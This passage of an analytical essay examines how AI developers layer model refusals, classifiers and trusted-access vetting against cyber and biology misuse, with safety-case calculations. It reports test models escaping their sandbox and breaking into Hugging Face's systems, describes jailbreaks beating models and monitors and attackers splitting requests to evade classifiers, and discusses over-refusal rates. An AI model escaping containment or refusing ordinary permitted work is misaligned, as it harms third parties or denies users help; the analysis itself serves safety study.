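So the classifiers intervened less and the model's own refusals got slightly weaker in the same release. Outside the few fields the classifiers cover, the instructions on claude.ai were the only reported measure to compensate for the weaker refusals. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that does not rule out less severe ones.

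Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks. If these reductions compound with the earlier ones, about 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks and 9% of the biology blocks remain. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions at different times and in different ways, and because the new classifier in July had first increased cybersecurity blocks.

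Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the classifiers got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the reported reductions were published without the miss rates needed to confirm this.

Some false alarms persist. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff describes an independent evaluation in which asking for a plan to make an application more secure triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8.

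Anthropic still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although it has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The newer models might be too capable for this role. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. An attacker whose blocked request went to Opus 5.5 would lose little help in finding flaws, unless that model's own safeguards stopped the request.

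## Verified users: what happens when layers are removed on purpose

A security engineer whose request falls back from Fable to Opus 4.8 gets a weaker answer, even if they have a good reason for asking. OpenAI and Anthropic try to solve this with trusted access, which gives verified users a version of the model with some safeguards reduced or removed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

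On 10 August 2026, OpenAI split Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the external safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model unchanged. Daybreak Red supplies a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI ran the same test on both tiers and on ordinary Sol, and the comparison comes close to a natural experiment on which layer was stopping requests.

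### What the Daybreak figures show

The test measures how often a model completes advanced cybersecurity requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login check. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Version | What differs from ordinary Sol | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | No system-level guardrails | 2.0% |
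| GPT-5.5-Cyber in Daybreak Red | An earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | Built on Sol, with training to refuse less | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol on its own would complete 20. The guardrails stop five of those, so their safety load here is only half a percentage point. Because Sol itself refused the other 98%, nearly all of the change came from retraining the model rather than from removing the guardrails.

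The half-point difference may not mean much, because OpenAI doesn't say how many requests the test contains. With 200 requests, it would be a difference of one completion. The gap between 2% and 95% is far too large to explain this way, but the figures are OpenAI's own. TechRadar noted in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it could not verify them independently.

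Sol itself refused 980 in every 1,000 of these requests, so the guardrails could make a difference on only the other 20. The test therefore doesn't show how well the guardrails recognize such requests, and they might have caught most of the 980 too. To find out, OpenAI would have to put Sol's guardrails around GPT-5.6-Cyber and run the test again.

The figures may also understate how much Daybreak Blue helps defenders. OpenAI recommends it for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches, and says the guardrails can block legitimate work of this kind. The test covers more aggressive tasks, which OpenAI directs to Red.

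### Why disguised requests are different

In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asks outright for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting passwords stored on a Mac. Sol refused with and without guardrails, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused; only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A model has little trouble recognizing a request that states its purpose so plainly, but a competent attacker would word it differently.

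Sol refuses nearly all blunt requests on its own, so the guardrails matter most when a user has a working jailbreak. When OpenAI used a jailbreak that got past Sol's refusals, the guardrails cut the share of hacking tasks solved from 83% to 10%. A Daybreak Blue user with such a jailbreak would face neither the refusals nor the guardrails.

OpenAI's other results also suggest that Sol's refusals depend heavily on how a task is presented. On ExploitBench, the exploit-development test, Sol in Daybreak Blue beat GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard limit of 300 turns, so it can clearly develop exploits and will do so in at least some settings. Sol's 2% completion rate measures its willingness on one set of prompts, and treating that rate as a limit on what a Blue user could get would be unwise.

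### What takes the place of the missing layers

For Daybreak users, OpenAI relies on checks on the person, the account and the actions an AI agent takes. Some of these checks prevent harm, while others only make misuse riskier to attempt or easier to discover.

| Control | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Prevents anonymous use and deters users whom OpenAI can trace | A real person with bad intentions |
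| Hardware security keys | Prevent a thief from logging in with only a stolen password | Misuse by the account's owner |
| Usage rules and legal attestations | Deter | Anyone willing to lie |
| Monitoring | Detects misuse, after which OpenAI can suspend access | Harm done before the alarm |
| Sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) | Prevents the agent from reaching other systems | Flaws in the sandbox |
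| Review of agent actions | Prevents actions that the reviewer rejects | Harmful actions that look authorized |

OpenAI requires identity checks for everyone in the program and, since 1 September, hardware keys for individual accounts. It depends more on its customers for sandboxing and action review, the controls that could stop a harmful action already under way. The company lists sandboxing as a best practice and "strongly" encourages users of its coding tool to turn on automatic review, which can block risky actions before they run.

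Developers who build their own agents have to set up more safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells them to compare each proposed action with the work they are authorized to do, hold ambiguous actions for a person to approve, and stop everything if the reviewer is unavailable. Approval for trusted access doesn't put these safeguards in place, so a careless customer can pass every identity check and still give an agent too much freedom.

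OpenAI monitors API traffic for patterns of suspicious activity and can suspend access to the model for a review if that activity passes a threshold. The suspension may cover a customer's whole organization unless the customer uses OpenAI's per-user identifiers. OpenAI can also block individual requests from organizations whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it has less history to examine afterwards. OpenAI admits that these systems sometimes flag legitimate security work, so verified users can still face false alarms.

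These controls matter more as the models improve. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after delaying GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argued that the two decisions were consistent because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High, and its framework sets restrictions based on a model's capability, not on who uses it. That explanation stopped holding about three months later, in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research that it rates Critical, to selected Daybreak Red customers.

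According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's behavior matches the user's authorization, and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. With these, OpenAI has put back some judgment of what the user is asking for, even in the most permissive tier. API requests must also come from approved networks by default.

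### Trusted access for biologists

Biologists have their own access programs, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research. What such programs can unlock depends on whether the model or the classifier was blocking requests, so the Daybreak results are a useful guide.

At Anthropic, the classifier accounts for most blocked harmless requests, since the model itself refuses almost none. Turning off the biology classifier should therefore give a researcher access to most of the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed to support cybersecurity and the life sciences, available only through trusted access. Like Mythos 5, it still has safeguards, but different ones.

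Anthropic also grants exemptions project by project. For its rare disease grants in July, it told applicants that they could use Claude Opus or other generally available models approved for biology, and that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Judging the project as well as the applicant is sensible because even a respected virologist can propose an unwise experiment.

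OpenAI restricts biology help through both model training and an external monitor. Trusted access relaxes some of the monitor's blocks on dual-use help, but the models are also trained to handle dual-use biology cautiously, and Sol did so on about 91% of test requests with no monitor running. A biologist exempt from the monitor might still get a general explanation instead of a usable protocol, much as Daybreak Blue left Sol's refusals in place. Lifting the model's own restrictions on dual-use help would require a model with different training, as in Daybreak Red. The current training also makes the model refuse to help with weaponization, whoever asks.

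### The case for checking the person

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the general argument for these programs. A question about which parts of a virus antibodies recognize might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to help the virus evade them. Both people can use the same words, so a rule based only on wording must allow both requests or refuse both. Models and classifiers also consider context, but they infer it from what the user writes, and a malicious user can lie.

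A better classifier would not stop an attacker who splits a dangerous project into reasonable questions, because refusing them all would also mean refusing many ordinary questions about biology.

Wybitul proposes requiring evidence that is harder to fake. A classifier decides whether an answer belongs to a risky category, such as advanced virology, and if it does, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials. Most content would need no verification. High-risk content would require an organizational email address and confirmation from the institution, checked by an outside company. Every version of the model would still refuse clearly harmful requests.

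The benefit of vetting depends on how well it separates honest from malicious applicants:

odds of malice after vetting = odds before × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

In the earlier invented example, one person in 1,000 is malicious, answering an honest person has a value of 1, and answering a malicious one does 5,000 in harm. If half of honest applicants pass the vetting and 5% of malicious ones do, the odds that an approved user is malicious fall tenfold, to about one in 10,000. The expected harm per answer drops from 5 to 0.5, so answering becomes worthwhile even with no other safeguard. But half the honest applicants still don't get access. If malicious applicants pass as often as honest ones, vetting doesn't reduce the expected harm per answer.

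The proposal still requires judging content, because a classifier has to recognize advanced virology. That is easier than judging whether the person asking means harm, but the classifier will still make mistakes. Wybitul suggests letting the model continue in borderline cases, with extra logging. Someone who splits a project into mundane questions would try to keep each one borderline, so I think the claim that access controls prevent such attacks is too strong, though they do make them harder when the pieces are recognizably specialized.

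Wybitul also sketches a way to build the classifier into the model as a small module that switches on when the model needs specialist knowledge, but describes the idea as theoretical and untested in large models.

### Real scientists, borrowed access

Credentials establish who someone is, but they may be weak evidence of what that person intends. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one user with ties to a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted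 models.

Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company acted because they were doing sensitive work and trying to hide it. One researcher, for example, used US-based infrastructure to conceal an unsupported location. These people were not in a trusted access program, so the cases don't show that vetting failed. But they suggest that an institutional email address would be poor evidence of good intentions, since some of the users probably had one.

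Anthropic got better evidence from users' behavior than from their affiliation, which is a reason to keep monitoring them after approval. It banned some accounts and applied a kind of reverse trusted access to suspicious ones, restricting them to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.

Shared access makes the person behind a request harder to identify. Some of the suspicious traffic reached Claude through a platform that served many life scientists. OpenAI deliberately shares access through its partner program, which lets companies such as Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into their own products and services. OpenAI may know a partner well but know little about its customers, so it has to rely on the partner's checks.

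### Who gets left out

The partner program exists partly because strict vetting favors large organizations. OpenAI presents it as a way for organizations to benefit from advanced cyber models without running a specialized program. According to International Business Times, OpenAI is also supporting a $1 billion program that lowers the cost for underfunded public bodies and essential services. Neither program does much to help an independent researcher who can afford the model but has no institution to vouch for them.

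Researchers abroad may have an even harder time, since verification is easiest where a developer already knows the institutions and can check documents. Nationality alone can be a barrier, as when the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Next Web reports that about 100 security researchers signed an open letter against that restriction, arguing that it took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk.

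The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Those attackers don't have to apply for access. The 2% completion rate makes the complaint understandable. The complaint is strongest for tasks that open models can already do. For tasks that only the newest closed models can do well enough, restricting those models still keeps the capability from attackers.

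Excluding defenders from the program could do a lot of harm because they couldn't use GPT-6 Cyber to look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity.

### Harm without a malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced cyber refusals. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Identity checks, security keys and legal attestations would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff were running the test.

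The same could happen to a Daybreak customer with a legitimate request. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. OpenAI reports that the new model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

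That is a large improvement, though the new model may do better partly because the test resembles its training. If the rate held in practice and runs were independent, a team that ran GPT-6 Cyber 1,000 times would still have about an even chance of at least one violation. Whether a violation did any damage would depend on how serious it was and whether the customer had set up the sandbox and action review properly.

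## How the exchange is measured: model cards, safety cases and outside tests

The Daybreak figures show which layer was stopping requests because OpenAI ran the same test on versions of Sol with different safeguards. Few releases include this kind of comparison. More often, a developer publishes a short table comparing the new model with the previous one and, for the most dangerous capabilities, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Either can be accurate without showing that a layer has weakened.

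### What Google's model cards track

For each Gemini release, Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a short document on how it built and tested the model. The cards for the Gemini 3 models cover both sides of the exchange by reporting changes since the previous model in policy violations and in "unjustified refusals", meaning over-refusal of borderline prompts.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without publishing its safety evaluations. It later published a six-page model card, but Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found the information in it "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments and said a fuller technical report would come later. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), Google DeepMind said it publishes such a report once per model family. Model cards therefore record most changes between reports.

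Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, showed an early sign of over-refusal that August. According to *AI 128 Four Hours Until Probably Not the Apocalypse*, its instruction-following score was down 10%, reportedly because of over-refusals. Google seems to have renamed this measure "unjustified refusals" in later model cards and reversed its sign, so a plus now apparently means that the model refuses more, rather than that it follows more instructions.

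Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) give these changes, in percentage points:

| | Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | −10.4 | +0.10 |
| Violations across languages | +0.2 | +0.11 |
| Violations in replies to images | +3.1 | −0.33 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 | −0.08 |

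Google labels every increase in the table "non-egregious", including the increase in refusals, so a plus sign most likely means a worse result in every row.

On text, Gemini 3 Pro broke the rules much less often than 2.5 Pro but refused more borderline prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic was doing with Claude. The drop in violations is nearly three times the rise in refusals, but the two were measured on different sets of prompts, so the ratio doesn't show whether Gemini became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more cautious.

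Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores differ very little from its predecessor's. Google wrote that the model outperforms its predecessor "across both safety and tone", although two of the three violation rates rose slightly. It also said that it expects some variation in these automated scores, and that its staff reviewed the flagged replies and found the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. A rise of a tenth of a point is probably not a concern by itself.

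The table also leaves out the violation rates, so a fall of 10.4 points could mean a drop from 12% to 1.6% or from 40% to 29.6%. Each score covers all of Google's content policies together, from hate speech to instructions for causing real-world harm, so an improvement on one could hide a decline on another. Google ran the tests during development, which suggests they measure the model without its product filters, but the cards don't specify this.

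### Gemini 4 and the choice of baseline

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, made it widely available about two weeks later, and published much more about it than about earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on misuse safeguards, with separate sections on how much harmful content the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack, each divided into cybersecurity and weapons. Reporting coverage and resistance separately is better than giving a single score, because a classifier can recognize nearly all plain requests and still fail against the first good jailbreak.

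In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reported that the scores for safety, tone and refusals all improved. But he complained that Google switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison model, so that Argon always came out ahead. He found the clearest case in the results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which has little to do with misuse, and said there were several others.

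Switching baselines between measures can make a mediocre model look like an improvement. Suppose one predecessor misses 4% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 9% of harmless ones, while another misses 9% and wrongly refuses 4%. A new model with a 7% error rate on both is better than the second predecessor on harmful requests and better than the first on harmless ones. Quoting only those two comparisons would suggest progress on both measures, though the new model's error rates fall between those of the old ones.

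Google says that Argon blocks more prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than earlier models. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks: a check of the request and the conversation, internal components that detect harmful inputs disguised as harmless, and continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning. The increase could mean that the model refuses more, that these layers catch more harmful prompts, or that they raise more false alarms.

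### How a slow decline can stay hidden

Suppose a model misses 4% of harmful requests, and each new release misses 0.3 percentage points more than the last. The developer tests every release on a fresh set of 2,000 harmful prompts. With samples this size, the margin of error on the difference between two consecutive releases is about ±1.2 points, so the developer can accurately report no significant change each time. By the tenth new release, the miss rate is 7%. Comparing that release with the original model would easily reveal the increase, since the 3-point difference is about twice its margin of error.

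Nobody can make that comparison from the Gemini cards. Adding up the changes in the table would put Gemini 3.1 Pro's text violations 10.3 points below those of 2.5 Pro and its unjustified refusals 3.6 points above. But Google DeepMind warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because it has improved its tests. Better tests are welcome, but after each improvement, readers can't compare new results with old ones unless Google also runs an older model on the new test and publishes the score.

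The problem grows with the number of releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists five main Flash models between December 2025 and September 2026, and the cards for the last three are dated within six weeks of each other. At that pace, changes too small to notice in one release could add up within a year. The published figures don't show that this has happened to Gemini, but they couldn't rule it out either.

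Other developers' results show that such drift can happen and how to detect it. OpenAI's drift on violent crime was visible because the company published three models' scores side by side. xAI's slip with Grok 4.1 became apparent when the company also ran a new audit on older models.

Google already uses a fixed reference point for dangerous capabilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets an alert threshold below each one. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model built before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. A series of small capability gains would therefore trigger the alert eventually, even if none of them mattered alone. The model cards have no comparable fixed threshold for refusals, so refusals might decline in small steps without triggering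 an alert.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Google did not need to rely much on safeguards to justify releasing Gemini 3 Pro, because it judged that the model had not reached any critical capability level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind calls this kind of argument an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability case argues that the system is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability.

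Argon is harder to defend that way because, according to thezvi, Google could not rule out that the model without mitigations was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons information. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs what Google calls a control safety case, an argument that the safeguards keep the risk low.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such a case for an imaginary developer. Several of them are from UK AISI, which also tests real safeguards. Their developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm, and the argument runs in four stages:

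1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each amount of time. An answer scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the same model with no safeguards.
2. The developer adjusts these results for safeguards that it tests separately. For example, it doesn't ban red-teamers, because constant bans would interrupt their work. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time that a second team needed to get a new account.
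3. An "uplift model" converts the time into risk. It uses two estimates about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000: how long they would be willing to spend on an attack, and how likely they would be to succeed after that long.
4. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the remainder with the threshold.

In simplified form, the calculation is:

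added harm = N × H × sum over t of w(t) × [P(t) − P₀(t)]

N is the number of attempts, H is the harm from a successful one, and w(t) is the share of novices willing to spend time t. P(t) is their chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, and P₀(t) is their chance without it. Safeguards reduce P(t) by using up some of the attacker's time.

The next table uses invented numbers. An attacker needs two weeks to get past the model's refusals and another six to get past the classifiers, or about two months in total. The middle rows give the chance of success.

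| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | No AI | No safeguards | Both layers | Classifiers only | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 3 months | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 5% | 1% | 5% | 4% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| **Successes per 10,000 attempts** | | 6.5 | 48 | 21.5 | 26 | 40 |
| **Added by the assistant** | | | 41.5 | 15 | 19.5 | 33.5 |

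If the threshold is 20 added successes per 10,000 attempts, the developer can't release the assistant without safeguards but can release it with both layers. The safeguards mainly hinder people with little time. They delay someone prepared to spend a year by two months, but that person still gets most of the benefit.

The estimates about people are the weakest inputs. If 10% of novices would spend a year, instead of 5%, the added successes with both layers double from 15 to 30, and the same safeguards no longer pass. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on expert surveys for these estimates, and nobody has good data on how long would-be terrorists persevere. Anthropic refused to set a numerical target for Claude Opus 4 for much the same reason. But a developer that avoids the numbers still has to make the same assumptions, and readers can't see which ones its decision depends on.

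### Where a weaker model would show up

In this safety case, a weaker model layer should reduce the time that the red team needs. In the "classifiers only" column, where there are no refusals, the attacker saves two weeks and the added successes rise from 15 to 19.5, but the assistant still passes. Outsiders would not see this change if the developer published only the verdict.

The red team's results might not show much either. Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation tests every safeguard except account bans together, so it produces one curve per person for all of them combined. If beating the model takes 10 hours and beating the classifiers takes 300, removing the refusals shortens the job by about 3%, far less than the likely difference between red-teamers. If a single jailbreak gets past both layers, the harder layer determines the time, and removing the easier one may save nothing.

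A weakened model could also go untested. The argument relies on the tested safeguards being no stronger than those in use, which is false if the developer tests one model and then puts the same classifiers around a successor that refuses less. Developers do reuse evidence across models. OpenAI, for example, carried its monitor results over to GPT-5.

The safety case also covers only one route to harm. A developer might write it about the risk from novices who want help with a pathogen, and a model that had become more willing to write scam messages would still pass.

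The method does handle slow decline better than model cards, though. The developer keeps red-teaming after release, including with new jailbreaks from social media and black markets, and compares each result with the same threshold, so ten small losses would eventually add up to a breach. The developer also promises to act before the estimated risk passes the threshold, for example by repairing a safeguard or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for this, a period they call arbitrary, and require the developer to estimate how much harm could occur in that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

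To show how much protection the model itself provides, the developer would have to run the red-team exercise on the model alone, on the classifiers around a model that never refuses, and on both together. That is up to three times the work. It would take less work to replay the prompts from the full exercise against each layer, as Sharma and colleagues did for some combinations of Claude's safeguards. Replayed attacks are less informative, though, because the attackers designed them for a different target.

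### What outside testers found

UK AISI has tested complete safeguard stacks from more than one developer. It repeatedly found jailbreaks that defeated both OpenAI's models and their monitors, sometimes within hours. It made slower progress against the safeguards for Claude Fable 5.

These results don't rank the developers, because UK AISI's access and testing time differed, but they show how much a safety case depends on who is attacking. If getting past the safeguards takes hours, an attacker who has a month loses almost none of it, and the added successes in the invented example approach the 41.5 of the unprotected model. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are on average more capable than the novices they represent, so that errors overstate the risk. By that standard, the effort UK AISI's experts needed is a lower limit on a novice's effort, and it may be far below what a novice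 would actually need. That gap closes once someone posts a working jailbreak online, because novices can then reuse the expert's work.

Outside tests also give a different kind of evidence about how correlated safeguards' failures are. Dung and Mai's hypothetical safeguards fail together because they share weaknesses, and researchers can look for such weaknesses by counting how often safeguards miss the same prompts in a fixed set. UK AISI instead searched for inputs that got past every safeguard. Two safeguards could have nearly independent misses on the fixed set and still share a weakness that a determined attacker could soon find. A low correlation on the fixed set is therefore good evidence about careless misuse but much weaker evidence about skilled attackers.

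### What the developers' frameworks require

The companies' safety frameworks mostly ask whether the safeguards are sufficient as a whole.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a common two-stage process. A developer first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer applies mitigations and decides whether the remaining, or "residual", risk is acceptable. The Forum treats the layers of mitigation as partly interchangeable, noting that models with stronger behavioral alignment (which includes refusal training) might need fewer access restrictions. It reports on its members' practices and doesn't set rules for them, but it clearly doesn't regard a minimum for each layer as normal practice.

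The closest thing to a rule about layers was the defense-in-depth criterion in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Claude Opus 4. It rules out relying on a single filter but sets no minimum for how much any layer must catch.

OpenAI has applied its Preparedness Framework in a similar way. It judged GPT-5.6's safeguards as a whole, so the model's slightly weaker biology scores did not have to delay the release.

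Google's approach calls for the developer to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low". When a model reaches a critical capability level, it needs mitigations, which the developer then has to justify together in a control safety case. A Gemini model could meet that test with weak refusals and excellent classifiers, or the reverse.

### Judging the whole stack or setting a floor for each layer

There is a clear case for judging the layers only by their combined result, because people are harmed by requests that get through all of them. If a classifier reliably blocks an answer, it makes no difference to the public whether the model would also have refused.

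Setting a minimum for each layer could even make things worse. A developer can most easily meet a minimum for refusals by making the model more cautious, which makes it less useful to honest users. GPT-5.4's many needless refusals in biology show how serious this problem can be. Work on meeting the minimum may also add nothing to overall protection, as happened with the extra rules in Yang's test of checks on AI agents. The attackers who worry developers most already know how to get around refusals, so a minimum for refusals would direct effort to the layer that does least to stop them.

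Judging the safeguards as a whole also lets a developer put protection where it works best. Anthropic could correct Fable 5's biology blocks without training a new model because a classifier was making them. If every layer had to meet a strict minimum, Anthropic might have had to keep the same over-refusals in the model, where they are harder to fix.

The argument for a minimum level of refusals by the model itself is that the deployed system can differ from the one tested. Classifiers go down, products ship without them, approved customers get exemptions, and somebody could steal the weights. In each case, protection depends on the model's own refusals.

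In the invented safety case, the assistant adds 15 successes per 10,000 attempts when both refusals and classifiers are working, and 33.5 when the classifiers are down. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the classifiers could be down for about 99 days before the annual average passed the threshold of 20. Without the refusals, the figures rise to 19.5 and 41.5, and the limit falls to about 8 days. The assistant passes in both cases, but with almost no margin for error in the second.

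Someone who favors judging the protections as a whole could answer that the problem is the lost margin, whichever layer lost it. If the developer improved the classifiers until they could delay an attacker by two months on their own, the added successes would return to 15 and the tolerable outage to about 69 days. This is a good answer if the developer actually makes the improvement and measures it. But an exchange that looks equal in normal operation can still leave the stack somewhat more fragile, since 69 days is less than 99.

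The value of strong refusals as a backup therefore depends largely on how quickly a developer would notice a classifier failure. A company that can detect a broken classifier within an hour and take the model offline has little use for them. But attackers don't spread their attempts evenly over the year, and an unreported jailbreak triggers no alarm. Over-refusal is also a weaker objection than it was to requiring a minimum level of refusals by the model, at least for the most severe biology requests. GPT-6 Astra handled those well on its own, with few needless refusals.

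A floor could avoid most of the harm its critics expect if it covered only requests for help with mass-casualty weapons, where few honest users would notice it, and left dual-use questions to classifiers and trusted access. The developer could use the safety case to work out how strong the refusals must be to keep the risk acceptable for as long as a classifier failure might go unnoticed. For fraud and harassment, which the frameworks mostly leave out, there is often no comparable classifier, so a floor for the model would be nearly the same as a standard for the whole stack.
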